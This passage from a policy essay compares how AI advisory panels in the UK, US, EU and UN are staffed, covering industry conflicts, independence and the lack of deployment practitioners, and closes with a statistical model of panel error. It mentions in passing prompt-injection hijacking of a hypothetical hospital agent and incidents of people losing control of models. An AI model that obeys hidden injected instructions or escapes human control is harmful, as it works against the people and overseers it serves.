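Just before closing that board, the government appointed an external advisory board for its £100 million Frontier AI Taskforce, the unit that became AISI. The Taskforce's first progress report named seven members. Three were national security officials, including the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Two were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Christiano had worked at OpenAI and then founded a non-profit research centre. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, an investor who was the prime minister's representative for that year's AI summit.

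This board was strong on security and the possible dangers of advanced systems, and it was more independent than the American bodies because none of its seven members worked for a frontier AI company. It was weaker on everyday use. Stokes-Lampard knew how clinics work, which matters for a question like the hospital agent, but her job wasn't to run their software. The former member of the data ethics board told Computer Weekly that attention to future "existential" risks was a way to avoid the details of what AI was already doing. This is one aggrieved opinion from someone who had just lost a seat and spoke anonymously. The list of members fits the criticism, but a unit created to assess frontier systems had good reason to choose people who studied them.

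The newest body is the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which Andy Burnham's government announced on 24 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) named Lord Vallance as its chair. He was the Government Chief Scientific Adviser from 2018 to 2023 and science minister until recently, and he reports directly to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the Taskforce, which also answers to the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service. In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that an official, Ollie Ilott, would also lead it, presumably as its senior civil servant.

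The Taskforce is hardly an advisory body, since its purpose is to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy and to spread the use of AI through public services. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) noted that the government gave few details of its remit. The launch announcement named no wider membership either, so it is too early to judge the Taskforce's balance in any of the four senses. The government says its model is the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce, and a unit of that kind would need people who can buy systems and make them work. Responsibility for AISI moved to the same central office, so the government's testers of frontier AI now sit close to the people promoting its use. Their warnings could reach the prime minister faster as a result, but could also be less welcome.

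On 23 September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that one of those testers, Jade Leung, would become the Taskforce's security adviser as well as AISI's vice-chair. She helped build AISI's technical research, so she brings experience of testing frontier AI. She had been AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, both full-time posts, and was giving them up at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. The new posts appear to take less of her time, since she is also taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government said it would appoint a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course".

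The table puts the six bodies side by side. Its groups describe employers, because that is what governments usually publish.

| Body | Date | Size | Members by group | Chair | Task | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Council (UK) | 2019 | 19 on its final list | 8 universities and research institutes, 6 companies, 5 others | Tabitha Goldstaub | Advise on AI policy and promote the growth and use of AI | Last met in June 2023 |
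| National AI Advisory Committee (US) | 2022 | 27 | 12 companies, 7 universities, 6 non-profits and foundations, 2 membership groups | Miriam Vogel | Advise the president on competitiveness, science and the workforce | First terms ran to 2025, with one further term possible |
| Frontier AI Taskforce advisory board (UK) | 2023 | 7 | 3 national security officials, 2 AI researchers, 1 doctor, 1 investor | Ian Hogarth chaired the Taskforce | Advise a unit that assessed frontier AI | The Taskforce became AISI in November 2023 |
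| AI Safety and Security Board (US) | 2024 | 22 | At least 10 company chiefs, with academics and politicians | Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary | Advise on safe use of AI in essential services | Memberships ended in January 2025 |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (US) | March 2026 | 13 first members and 2 co-chairs | 12 business, 1 university | David Sacks and Michael Kratsios | Advise the president on science and technology | More members promised, no sign of any by October 2026 |
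| Prime Minister's AI Taskforce (UK) | July 2026 | No wider membership announced | Ministers and officials named so far | Lord Vallance | Direct and carry out the government's AI strategy | Jade Leung became security adviser in September 2026 |

Nvidia had a seat on all three American bodies. One of its vice presidents sat on the 2022 committee, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, sat on the homeland security board and now sits on the president's council. Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD also served on both the board and the council. Company chiefs therefore held seats before the Trump administration, but in 2026 they took nearly all of them.

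### Counting the president's council twice

Twelve of the council's 13 members come from business, which makes it a good test of whether a panel drawn mostly from industry includes anyone who runs AI systems. The answer depends on the coding rules, so this section starts with them.

The employer count lists each member under the organisation where they held a main post in March 2026. The daily work count excludes training and past jobs, and uses the same four kinds of adviser as before. Investors count as executives, and academic researchers must publish on AI or its effects. Forecasters must make predictions as a main part of their job, and deployment practitioners must have a published description that shows them doing hands-on work on AI systems in service. Anyone else is counted as "other".

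The posts below come from Taylor, PC Gamer, and the lists in FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel* and PYMNTS's *Trump Appoints 13 Tech Leaders to Emerging Technologies Advisory Committee*.

| Member | Main post in March 2026 | Employer | Daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | General partner, Andreessen Horowitz | Investment firm | Executive |
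| Sergey Brin | Co-founder of Google, "current AI researcher" | Company | Other (uncertain) |
| Safra Catz | Executive vice chair, Oracle | Company | Executive |
| Michael Dell | Chairman and chief executive, Dell Technologies | Company | Executive |
| Jacob DeWitte | Chief executive, Oklo (nuclear power) | Company | Executive |
| Fred Ehrsam | Chief executive, Nudge (neurotechnology) | Company | Executive |
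| Larry Ellison | Executive chairman or chief technology officer, Oracle (lists differ) | Company | Executive |
| David Friedberg | Chief executive, Ohalo Genetics | Company | Executive |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive, Nvidia | Company | Executive |
| John Martinis | Professor of physics, University of California, Santa Barbara | University | Other (quantum physicist) |
| Bob Mumgaard | Chief executive, Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Company | Executive |
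| Lisa Su | Chief executive, AMD | Company | Executive |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | Company | Executive |

The council has eleven members from companies, one investor and one member from a university. Eleven of the thirteen work day to day as executives, and none works as an academic researcher, forecaster or deployment practitioner.

Three of these codings are open to argument. Martinis is the council's only academic, but he shared a Nobel Prize for quantum physics and isn't known for AI research. PYMNTS lists him as emeritus, so even "professor" may overstate his current university work. PC Gamer describes Brin in only three words. If that description is accurate, he does research at a company that ships AI products, and he may also help deploy them. Ellison is chief technology officer in FedScoop's list, executive chairman in Taylor's and chief executive in PC Gamer's.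 He counts as an executive here because the chief technology officer of a company as large as Oracle mostly directs other people. Recoding both Brin and Ellison would bring the total to two deployment practitioners out of 13, which is probably the most these descriptions allow.

People at the smaller companies could also be doing some hands-on work that their job titles don't show, but those companies work on nuclear power, fusion, genetics and neurotechnology, and AI systems aren't their main product.

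The council mainly lost academics and technical leaders in 2026, and it may never have had many deployment practitioners. Taylor counted 15 people who served on it in Trump's first term: eight university scientists, two chief executives, and five company heads of research or chief technology officers. Nature counted seven academics and six industry members for the same council, excluding the chair, and the counts may differ because membership changed. Under Joe Biden, Nature counted 28 members besides the chairs, 19 of them academic researchers. The industry members of these earlier councils were probably closer to the technology than a chief executive is, but most would count as executives or company researchers under the rule used here.

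### The case for and against executives

An executive's most distinctive asset is the authority to commit a company. An engineer can explain why her company should report break-ins to the government within a day, but only her chief executive can promise that it will. Similarly, a panel of professors could have proposed outside audits of the safety of AI systems, but only technology leaders could accept them for their companies, as they did in a voluntary agreement that Trump brokered in September 2026.

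Executives also know their companies' plans. The head of a chip maker sees orders long before the data centres open, and the head of an AI company knows roughly what it will release next. A forecaster has to estimate both from public trends. Huang and Su can probably tell a government more than any academic could about how much computing power companies will have in two years.

PC Gamer found online commenters arguing that the heads of technology companies are better placed than the researchers they employ to see what matters for policy. Collins and Evans recorded a similar argument from managers of large physics projects. It has some force, because a chief executive has to weigh cost, law, staff and customers together. These executives also know some engineering. Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard have doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the National Academies' *NAE Members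 Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) lists Brin, Huang and Su as members of the National Academy of Engineering.

The main objection, made by Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, is that nearly every member has a "direct financial stake" in the policies on which the council will advise. R&D World's *A science council without scientists*, which carried her remarks, added that Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and that Google was defending several federal competition cases. A stake doesn't make advice wrong, and these stakes are public, so officials can allow for them. An interest that most members share is harder to allow for, because members then have little reason to challenge it. Nvidia and AMD, for example, are rivals, but both would like to sell more advanced chips abroad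 than export limits allow.

The council doesn't even represent all of the industry's interests. Fortune (2026) noted that Trump left out Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The 13 members represent only two of the companies that build frontier AI, Google and Meta. This weakens the two best arguments for appointing executives, because nobody on the council can make promises for OpenAI or Anthropic, or knows their plans. A chief executive also doesn't commit her company to anything if she speaks only as an individual, as members of Britain's AI Council did.

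The other objection is that executives are far from operations, and how much this matters depends more on the question. It hardly matters for advice on chip supply, but it matters a great deal for the hospital agent, because the useful facts come from watching the live system. An executive could ask her staff, but she has to know what to ask, and they may soften bad news.

Staff can partly make up for the engineers the president's council lacks. Subcommittees do most of the council's work, and the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre in Washington, largely prepares the council's reports. The institute's analysts can interview such engineers, though council members still influence which questions the analysts pursue and which findings reach the president.

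A government can also get much of what executives offer without appointing them. Trump obtained the September promises by negotiating with companies, not through their seats on his council, and officials can ask a company about its plans in a private meeting. Officials could also interview deployment practitioners, but they would need to know which systems to ask about, and a member who had run such systems could tell them.

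## Independence: the European Union and United Nations panels

The European Union's Scientific Panel on AI excludes anyone who works for a company that supplies AI systems, so Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who sit on President Trump's science council, could not join it. The United Nations has no such rule, and its panel includes research leaders from Google DeepMind and Meta. Both organisations call their experts independent, so they must define the word differently.

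### Independent of whom?

An adviser is independent of companies if she owns no shares in any firm with a stake in the advice, and no such firm pays her or funds her laboratory. She is independent of states if no government can tell her what to conclude, edit what she writes or remove her for writing it. She is less independent of her own research programme the more her reputation and future grants depend on the answer.

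Suppose the health ministry asks a professor about the hospital agent. She takes no money from software companies, and no minister has power over her. But she has spent ten years arguing that attackers can easily hijack such agents with hidden instructions, and her best-known work will matter less if the panel decides that the risk is small. She may well be right, and the ministry wants her because of those ten years of work. Excluding every adviser with a position to defend would rule out most of the people who know the subject. It is more practical to also appoint someone who has argued the opposite, and to show readers who holds which view.

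Having one of these kinds of independence doesn't guarantee the others. A tester at AISI takes no money from companies but works for the British government, and a professor with no ties to either may still be biased toward their own theory.

### Should the people who build AI systems assess them?

The argument for keeping builders off assessment panels has four premises:

- People who build AI systems gain or lose from what an assessment concludes.
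- That stake can bend the assessment, and neither disclosure nor stepping out of particular discussions reliably corrects it.
- Regulators have to defend decisions that rest on the assessment, so the assessors must look impartial as well as be impartial.
- Enough people without such a stake know enough to do the job.

Builders all have stakes in an assessment, but their stakes differ. An engineer who connects another company's agent to hospital records might gain from exposing its faults, and an employee of a rival supplier certainly would. Academics and non-profit researchers can also gain, because alarming findings may bring them grants. Still, a professor has far less to lose from a verdict than a company whose product the regulator might restrict. The premise is stronger for staff of the companies under assessment than for others who build with AI.

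There is more dispute over whether conflicts of interest can be managed. British committees and the UN rely on disclosure, and in Britain members with a conflict also withdraw from the relevant discussions. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, a submission by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, rejects this approach for the EU panel. It quotes David Michaels, a former head of workplace safety in the American government: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The best evidence on how much such conflicts matter comes from committees that advise on drug approvals, not from AI. Whatever that evidence shows, withdrawal is hard to apply in this field. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so an employee of one of them would have to leave the room for most of the panel's business.

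ICCL also argued that appearances matter. It warned that AI providers would challenge decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, and cited a pharmaceuticals case in which such a challenge had succeeded. A court is probably more likely to overturn a decision because a rival's employee helped make it than because nobody on the panel had trained a large model, though companies will call a panel without that experience ignorant.

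The premise most open to challenge is that outsiders know enough. Companies have tested models that nobody else has seen, and they know about failures they never published. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) recommends keeping industry off the main expert committee, but it also states that industry professionals have "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks". ICCL itself argues that AI providers have spent years funding think tanks and capturing academia. If that is true, there are fewer independent outsiders to choose from.

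An engineer at a frontier AI company has usually promised to keep its secrets, and joining a panel in a personal capacity doesn't release her from that promise. The panel gets her judgement, but not necessarily her employer's test results. To obtain those, a regulator needs either the company's consent or a legal power to demand documents.

But someone who has trained large models knows things that documents leave out, such as which tests are easy to pass and which results look too good. A panel without that experience may not know what to demand. Former employees can supply some of it, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly because the leading models change every few months.

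So the argument is a fairly strong reason not to let companies' staff decide what an assessment concludes, but a much weaker reason to stop them from providing information for it.

### The expert group of 2018

The EU had earlier put companies and critics in the same group. In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from business, universities and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines. When the guidelines came out in April 2019, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, attacked the process in the German newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, complaining that industry dominated the group and that only four of the 52 members were ethicists.

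Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their examples included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Metzinger said other members objected to the phrase and to the word "non-negotiable", and the final text listed "critical concerns" instead. He called the result ethics washing, though he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

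This is one participant's account of a dispute he lost. It suggests that a large industry presence can soften a group's wording. But one of the two people drafting the red lines worked for a company, so employment didn't determine which side a member took. Despite the softer wording, the EU's AI Act of 2024 banned some kinds of social scoring.

### Two bodies in Brussels

The AI Act puts assessors in a Scientific Panel (Article 68) and interest groups in a separate Advisory Forum (Article 67). According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, the forum's membership must be "balanced with regard to commercial and non-commercial interests", and its commercial members must be balanced between small and larger firms.

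The panel has stronger powers than the forum. If it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, a simple majority of its members can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on such models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission can then demand information from the company, evaluate the model and ask for measures to reduce the risk. The forum prepares opinions when the Commission or the member states' AI Board requests them. Companies can therefore advise through the forum but have no vote on alerts, which might start an investigation.

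### Who can join the Scientific Panel

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required a doctorate or equivalent experience, and "proven scientific impact" on AI research or on the study of AI's effects. Candidates also had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, from testing models to measuring the computing power used in training. One area covered forecasting of AI capabilities and another covered incident response, so forecasters and security responders could meet this requirement.

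Deployment practitioners found it harder to qualify. The ban covers employees of any provider of any AI system, so it excludes an engineer at a small firm that sells appointment software that includes some AI, even though she has no connection with frontier AI. The engineer who runs the hospital's agent might pass if the hospital only uses other companies' systems, but she would still have to show scientific impact, which running a hospital's software doesn't usually produce. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, had asked for the rules to name technical skills such as training methods, testing and safety engineering, which would have helped engineers from laboratories more than those from hospitals.

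The ban on contracts is less clear than the ban on employment. The call excludes anyone in a contractual relationship with a provider, while the underlying rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), add that the relationship is one "which could affect their independence". The difference matters for outside evaluators, who often need an agreement with a company before they can test an unreleased model. *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, argued that an effective panel needs such evaluators. The call's wording could disqualify them because of these agreements, while the regulation leaves room to consider whether a particular agreement compromises an evaluator's independence.

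Ties other than current employment don't automatically disqualify a candidate, but she has to declare them. The form covers five years of jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and research support, including support to her institution, as well as current investments and relevant interests of close family. The rules require the Commission to publish these declarations. A professor whose laboratory took a company's grant three years ago can still qualify, and readers can look up the grant.

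### The sixty members

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026. It says most of the 60 members work in academia, and the rest come from independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

The rules don't exclude former employees of AI companies. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, for instance, both used to work at OpenAI. They give the panel some of the inside knowledge it would otherwise lack, though not of what OpenAI is building now.

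A few institutions supplied several panellists each. The University of Cambridge counted five from its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, three of them current members and two former. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced another three. People who have worked in the same place are more likely to have read the same papers and to share assumptions about which risks matter, though they can still disagree.

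Another member, Mantas Mazeika, works for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit known for its warnings about catastrophic risk. When CAIS announced his appointment, it described its mission as turning safety research into governance and said the panel's mandate "sits squarely within that objective". This is not improper, since CAIS isn't an AI provider and Mazeika serves in a personal capacity, but critics would have objected if a company had described a seat in the same way. The EU's test of independence was not designed to cover this kind of interest.

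Nationality also limits who can be chosen. The panel must have between one and three nationals of each country in the EU or the European Economic Area, provided that suitable people apply and the panel still has the expertise it needs. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. The published list has 49 members from them, with every EU country represented, and 11 from elsewhere, which is one fewer than the maximum allowed. According to the Tech Policy Press article, it was doubtful that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the work, and it would have been better to have no quotas.

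Members are not delegates, despite the quota. Under Article 68, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they may neither "seek nor take instructions from anyone". The panel depends much more on the Commission, which selects the members, helps to run the secretariat and chooses who leads each task. This could become awkward if members thought the AI Office was enforcing the law too timidly. But they can prepare an alert on their own initiative, so the Commission can't keep a subject off the agenda by not asking about it.

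### Getting at what companies know

The EU addresses the access objection mainly through the power to demand information. The member in charge of a task can ask the Commission to request documents from a company if at least a third of the panel agrees, which means 20 members when the panel is full. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account, and can refuse it.

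If the company hands over the documents, only the member in charge and that task's contributors can read them, normally three people at most. An alert needs a majority of the panel, so if a case depended on confidential documents, at least 28 of the 31 members voting for an alert might have to rely on a colleague's account of them. It is therefore important that at least one of the three readers knows how companies test their models.

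The panel can also hold hearings with outsiders, including companies, and must publish the conclusions. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it first met in person on 23 November, nearly six months after its appointment. Its sixty members have other jobs, so they can't follow frontier AI from day to day.

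### Is the Advisory Forum balanced?

The Advisory Forum has 174 members from more than 700 applications, according to the European Commission, plus five permanent members from EU agencies and standards bodies. Employees of AI providers can join, and companies of all sizes have seats.

*Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), disputes that the forum is balanced. ECNL counted 36 of the forum's 174 members, about a fifth, from organisations registered as non-profit. It asked whether the forum would become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses". ECNL has an interest in the question because one of its staff sits on the forum and it would like groups like itself to have more influence.

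Its count also doesn't quite measure what the law requires, because a public university may have no commercial interest without being registered as a non-profit, and a trade association may be registered as one while speaking for companies. The count could therefore overstate or understate how evenly the forum is split. Someone would have to classify all 174 members by interest to find out.

ECNL's complaint about timing is easier to confirm. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission didn't appoint the forum until June 2026. In April 2026, thirty organisations and five individuals protested in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. They argued that without the forum, influence depended on contacts and on being near Brussels, which put groups representing the people most affected by AI at a disadvantage. While there was no forum to advise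 them, the Commission worked on guidelines for high-risk systems and the EU negotiated amendments to the AI Act.

The forum's size is also a problem. It has 179 members, whereas *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2023) recommended an expert group of around 30 for that EU law. A forum this large will have to do most of its work in subgroups, so the balance of each subgroup may matter more than the balance of the whole.

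### The United Nations panel

About one in 65 applicants won a seat on the UN panel. The open call ran for five weeks in autumn 2025, and the General Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026. The UN's *FAQ* lists the selection criteria as expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender, with "due consideration" given to nominations from member states. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, and no more than two members share a nationality. On 3 March the members elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

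Unlike the High-Level Advisory Body that proposed it, the UN panel is permanent, and states vote on its members. The vote gives the panel more authority with governments, but it also lets them have more say over who sits on it.

The count below uses the short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. For anyone with two posts, it uses the one that appears to be their main job.

| Main post | Members | Examples |
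|---|---|---|
| University | 26 | Yoshua Bengio (Montréal), Sonia Livingstone (London School of Economics), Joyce Nakatumba Nabende (Makerere) |
| Company | 7 | Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce) |
| Public laboratory or programme | 3 | Qinghua Lu (CSIRO, Australia), Jian Wang (Zhejiang Lab, China) |
| Non-profit or media | 2 | Maria Ressa (Rappler), Bilal Mateen (the health organisation PATH) |
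| Not stated | 2 | Carlos Coello Coello, Haitao Song |

A few of these classifications are debatable. Savarese is also a professor at Stanford, and Andrei Neznamov, counted under the Russian bank Sberbank, also has a post at a research institute. Coello Coello's biography describes only his research, so he is probably a 27th academic. Three of the academics are also founders, co-founders or founding partners of companies, which brings the number of members with a company role to ten, a quarter of the panel.

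The company members mostly lead research. None of the 40 biographies clearly describes a deployment practitioner, and none presents its subject as a forecaster. Leslie Teo, who leads the development of an open-source language model for South-East Asia, and Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer, seem to work most closely with systems in use. Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business and designed its architecture, but he now directs a laboratory. The UN gained industrial researchers by admitting people from companies, which the EU's ban would have prevented, but it apparently gained no additional people who keep systems running.

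Counting members by workplace also changes the geographical balance. Six members work at American universities, but the list gives the United States as the country of only two. The other four are listed under Senegal, Iran, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They may know a good deal about AI's effects in those countries, but they share a research environment with their American colleagues.

### The critique of July 2026

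The UN panel released its preliminary report for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. On 8 July, researchers at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's report left its independence unproven (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026).

The critics complained first about money and interests. The report named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. It also included no declarations of interest for individual members, although the UN requires members to disclose their interests to it. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual forms confidential and has a committee review them. The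 UN panel therefore has a respectable precedent for keeping disclosures private. But seven of its members work for companies, and publishing the disclosures would let readers check what other interests they and the academics have. This is the critics' best point, and the UN could address it easily because it already collects the information.

The critics also found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's findings, as they do when they approve the climate panel's summary line by line. On paper the UN has answered this, since the findings need no UN review or approval. The critics' concern about the secretariat is harder to dismiss. The secretariat sits mainly in a UN office that does its own digital policy work, and the critics want a firewall between the two. The UN says the secretariat supports the panel without directing its science.

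The complaint about disagreement is also strong. The panel's mandate includes documenting where scientists disagree, but critics say the report presented a consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point". A minister can't tell from that phrase whether one member doubted a finding or nineteen did. A panel of 40 could record minority positions without naming anyone, as British committees are supposed to do.

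Another criticism, related to the access objection, is that the report relied heavily on benchmark scores and other evidence from developers or people close to them, despite warning that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Excluding company employees wouldn't have solved this, because a panel that synthesises existing research has to use the evidence that exists, and companies produce much of it. But the panel can say how far it trusts each piece of evidence and why.

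Finally, the critics observed that the report put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covered harms from existing systems in less depth, and that this emphasis matched the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. They objected that the panel hadn't explained how it chose its priorities, but said they did not doubt those members' integrity.

The resemblance is suggestive but doesn't show that membership caused the emphasis. Judging by their biographies, most panel members work on other subjects, such as human-computer interaction, children's rights, health or languages. If research interests did shape the report, a few members must have had more influence than the majority. The majority may also have considered how fast frontier systems were changing and agreed that they deserved the space. A published record of how the panel ranked its topics would help distinguish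 these explanations.

The critics have research programmes too. Virginia Dignum is a professor of responsible AI, and the harms she and her colleagues wanted the panel to emphasise are close to the subjects they study. She also disclosed that she had sat on the High-Level Advisory Body, so she knows unusually well what the panel's designers intended and may be attached to her own idea of the panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed receiving grants from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's funders. These interests don't make the criticisms wrong, and readers can consider them only because the authors and the editor disclosed them.

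### Other ways to bring builders in

In April 2025, before the Assembly settled the UN panel's design, Morse and colleagues at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative proposed a different one. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the main report. It would exclude anyone with a current job in industry or government, or significant consulting income from either, but former employees could join. These rules would have excluded at least the seven company members of the actual panel.

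Companies would have sat on a separate industry council, which would have met the expert committee at least three times a year and commented on drafts. Morse and colleagues wanted the council to include large and small developers, firms that build applications, and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). They thought regular meetings would make companies more willing to share what they know. Each of four working groups could also have included up to three experts with industry ties.

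The proposal is unusual in naming deployers, but a hospital or an airline with a seat on the industry council might well send an executive or a lobbyist. If the council's rules specified people who run the systems, it could give the experts practical knowledge of deployment, which neither the EU panel nor the UN panel clearly has.

The Oxford proposal would have given the panel less independence from governments than the arrangement the UN adopted. A council of 40 governments would have approved the experts and the final report, and could have rewritten the text by a two-thirds majority. Morse and colleagues argued that governments pay more attention to a report they have approved. That is plausible, but two-thirds of the council could also have removed a finding that embarrassed them.

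States and companies can comment on the International AI Safety Report, but neither controls the text. The state-nominated panel reviewed the 2026 edition, as did 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the writing team had full discretion over the content, so companies could point out factual mistakes about their models but couldn't insist on changes. None of the writers is listed with a company that develops frontier AI.

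This arrangement protects fairly well against influence from companies and states, provided that the writers use their discretion. It protects less against the influence of the writers' own research programmes, because no rule requires the writing team to include people who disagree about which risks matter. The 2026 edition also drew on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, so forecasters contributed evidence without needing seats. Practitioners could contribute in the same way if someone collected their observations as systematically as the institute collects forecasts.

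The three international efforts also share people. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the safety report. Of the EU panel's 60 members, three besides Bengio had formal roles in the report, and six more are listed among its informal reviewers. Expertise in frontier AI is scarce, so some overlap is hard to avoid. But a government that gets the same warning from all three shouldn't treat it as three independent opinions.

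## How the membership of a panel can change its advice

Ten advisers who trained together and read the same papers give a government less information than ten independent advisers would. Similarly, three panels with overlapping members give it less than three panels with separate members. Membership can also change which questions a panel asks, which evidence it accepts, and whether anyone notices that hospitals or companies couldn't carry out its recommendations.

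### What to look for

A panel of computer scientists advising on the hospital agent might ask how often attackers can trick it. An engineer who runs hospital systems might also ask who can cut off its access overnight. If members shape the questions like this, the minutes should show them raising subjects from their own work, and the agenda should change when the membership does. Questions that nobody thought of won't appear in the minutes, so outsiders have to identify them, as critics of the UN panel's emphasis on frontier AI tried to do.

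Panel members who agree on the question can still disagree about which studies count. Two panels with the same question would then cite different evidence, and their conclusions would be closer if both had to use the same list of studies. *The impending pandemic of resistant organisms*, a viewpoint article, describes a possible example from a committee that advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on infection control. Most of its members came from the healthcare industry, and critics said its draft guidance ignored what aerosol scientists know about airborne disease. The committee approved the draft unanimously, but the CDC's leaders sent it back and asked, among other things, whether to recommend N95 respirators (masks that filter fine particles) against every airborne pathogen. The unanimous vote doesn't show that the members were like-minded, because a varied panel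 with clear evidence would also vote unanimously. The article also sides with the critics.

Panel members with similar training should tend to err in the same direction, so mixed panels should be more accurate on average over many questions. To study how judgements combine, a researcher needs each member's written estimate from before the discussion and, later, the right answer. Most panels publish only an agreed text, which hides the members' individual estimates and errors.

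The effect of a member's operational knowledge should appear when officials try to carry out the panel's advice. Suppose a panel recommends that every hospital be able to disconnect its agent within an hour. An engineer on the panel might point out that the agent shares a login with the laboratory system, so disconnecting it would also stop the blood results. Without such a member, officials would more often have to amend or abandon the panel's recommendations, as the scientists in Cumbria abandoned their fenced sheep trial.

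In *FDA's Use of Advisory Committees* (2024), a survey by the consultancy 3D Communications, one respondent complained that too many of the people involved in the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weren't caring for patients. Another wanted members without specialist knowledge to keep their votes because they had no "skin in the game".

Companies can also use this argument for their own ends. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* quotes an industry letter about a committee that excluded industry scientists. In it, the company doubted that the members knew enough about cigarettes and offered its own expertise. The doubt may have been fair, but the company had a great deal to lose from the report.

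### The error of an average

The way judgements combine is the easiest of these mechanisms to express in mathematics. Suppose the ministry asks a panel how many weeks public hospitals would need to give every agent its own login, and averages the answers. Each member's error is the difference between her answer and the true number. Assume that no member tends to answer too high or too low over many such questions. The variance of each member's errors, s², is then the average squared error, and s is the size of a typical error. The correlation r measures how closely two members' errors move together, and is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in exact step.

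The error of the average is the sum of the n members' errors divided by n, so its variance is the variance of that sum divided by n². The sum's variance contains s² once for each member, which makes ns². It also contains rs² once for each ordered pair of members, which makes n(n − 1)rs². Adding the two and dividing by n² gives:

s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

A larger panel reduces only the part of the variance that comes from errors its members don't share. If ten researchers each have a typical error of one week, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of their average estimate is 0.6 + 0.4/10, or 0.64. With a hundred such researchers it would be 0.604, and no number of them could bring it below 0.6.

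If five equally accurate practitioners replace five of the researchers, the correlation might stay at 0.6 within each group but be only 0.1 between a researcher and a practitioner, because they learned about hospitals in different ways. In that case, the average of each group of five has a variance of 0.6 + 0.4/5, or 0.68, and the covariance between the two averages is 0.1. The whole panel's average therefore has a variance of (0.68 + 0.68 + 2 × 0.1)/4, or 0.39, and its typical error falls from 0.8 weeks to about 0.62.

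Most of this gain comes from the first few practitioners.

| Practitioners on a panel of ten | Variance of the panel's average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.39 |

A mixed panel can do better than ten researchers even if the practitioners are less accurate than the researchers. If the practitioners' typical error is k weeks, the evenly mixed panel's variance is (0.68 + 0.68k² + 0.2k)/4. This is below 0.64, the variance for ten researchers, until k reaches about 1.5. Above that, the practitioners' larger errors outweigh the benefit of their independence.

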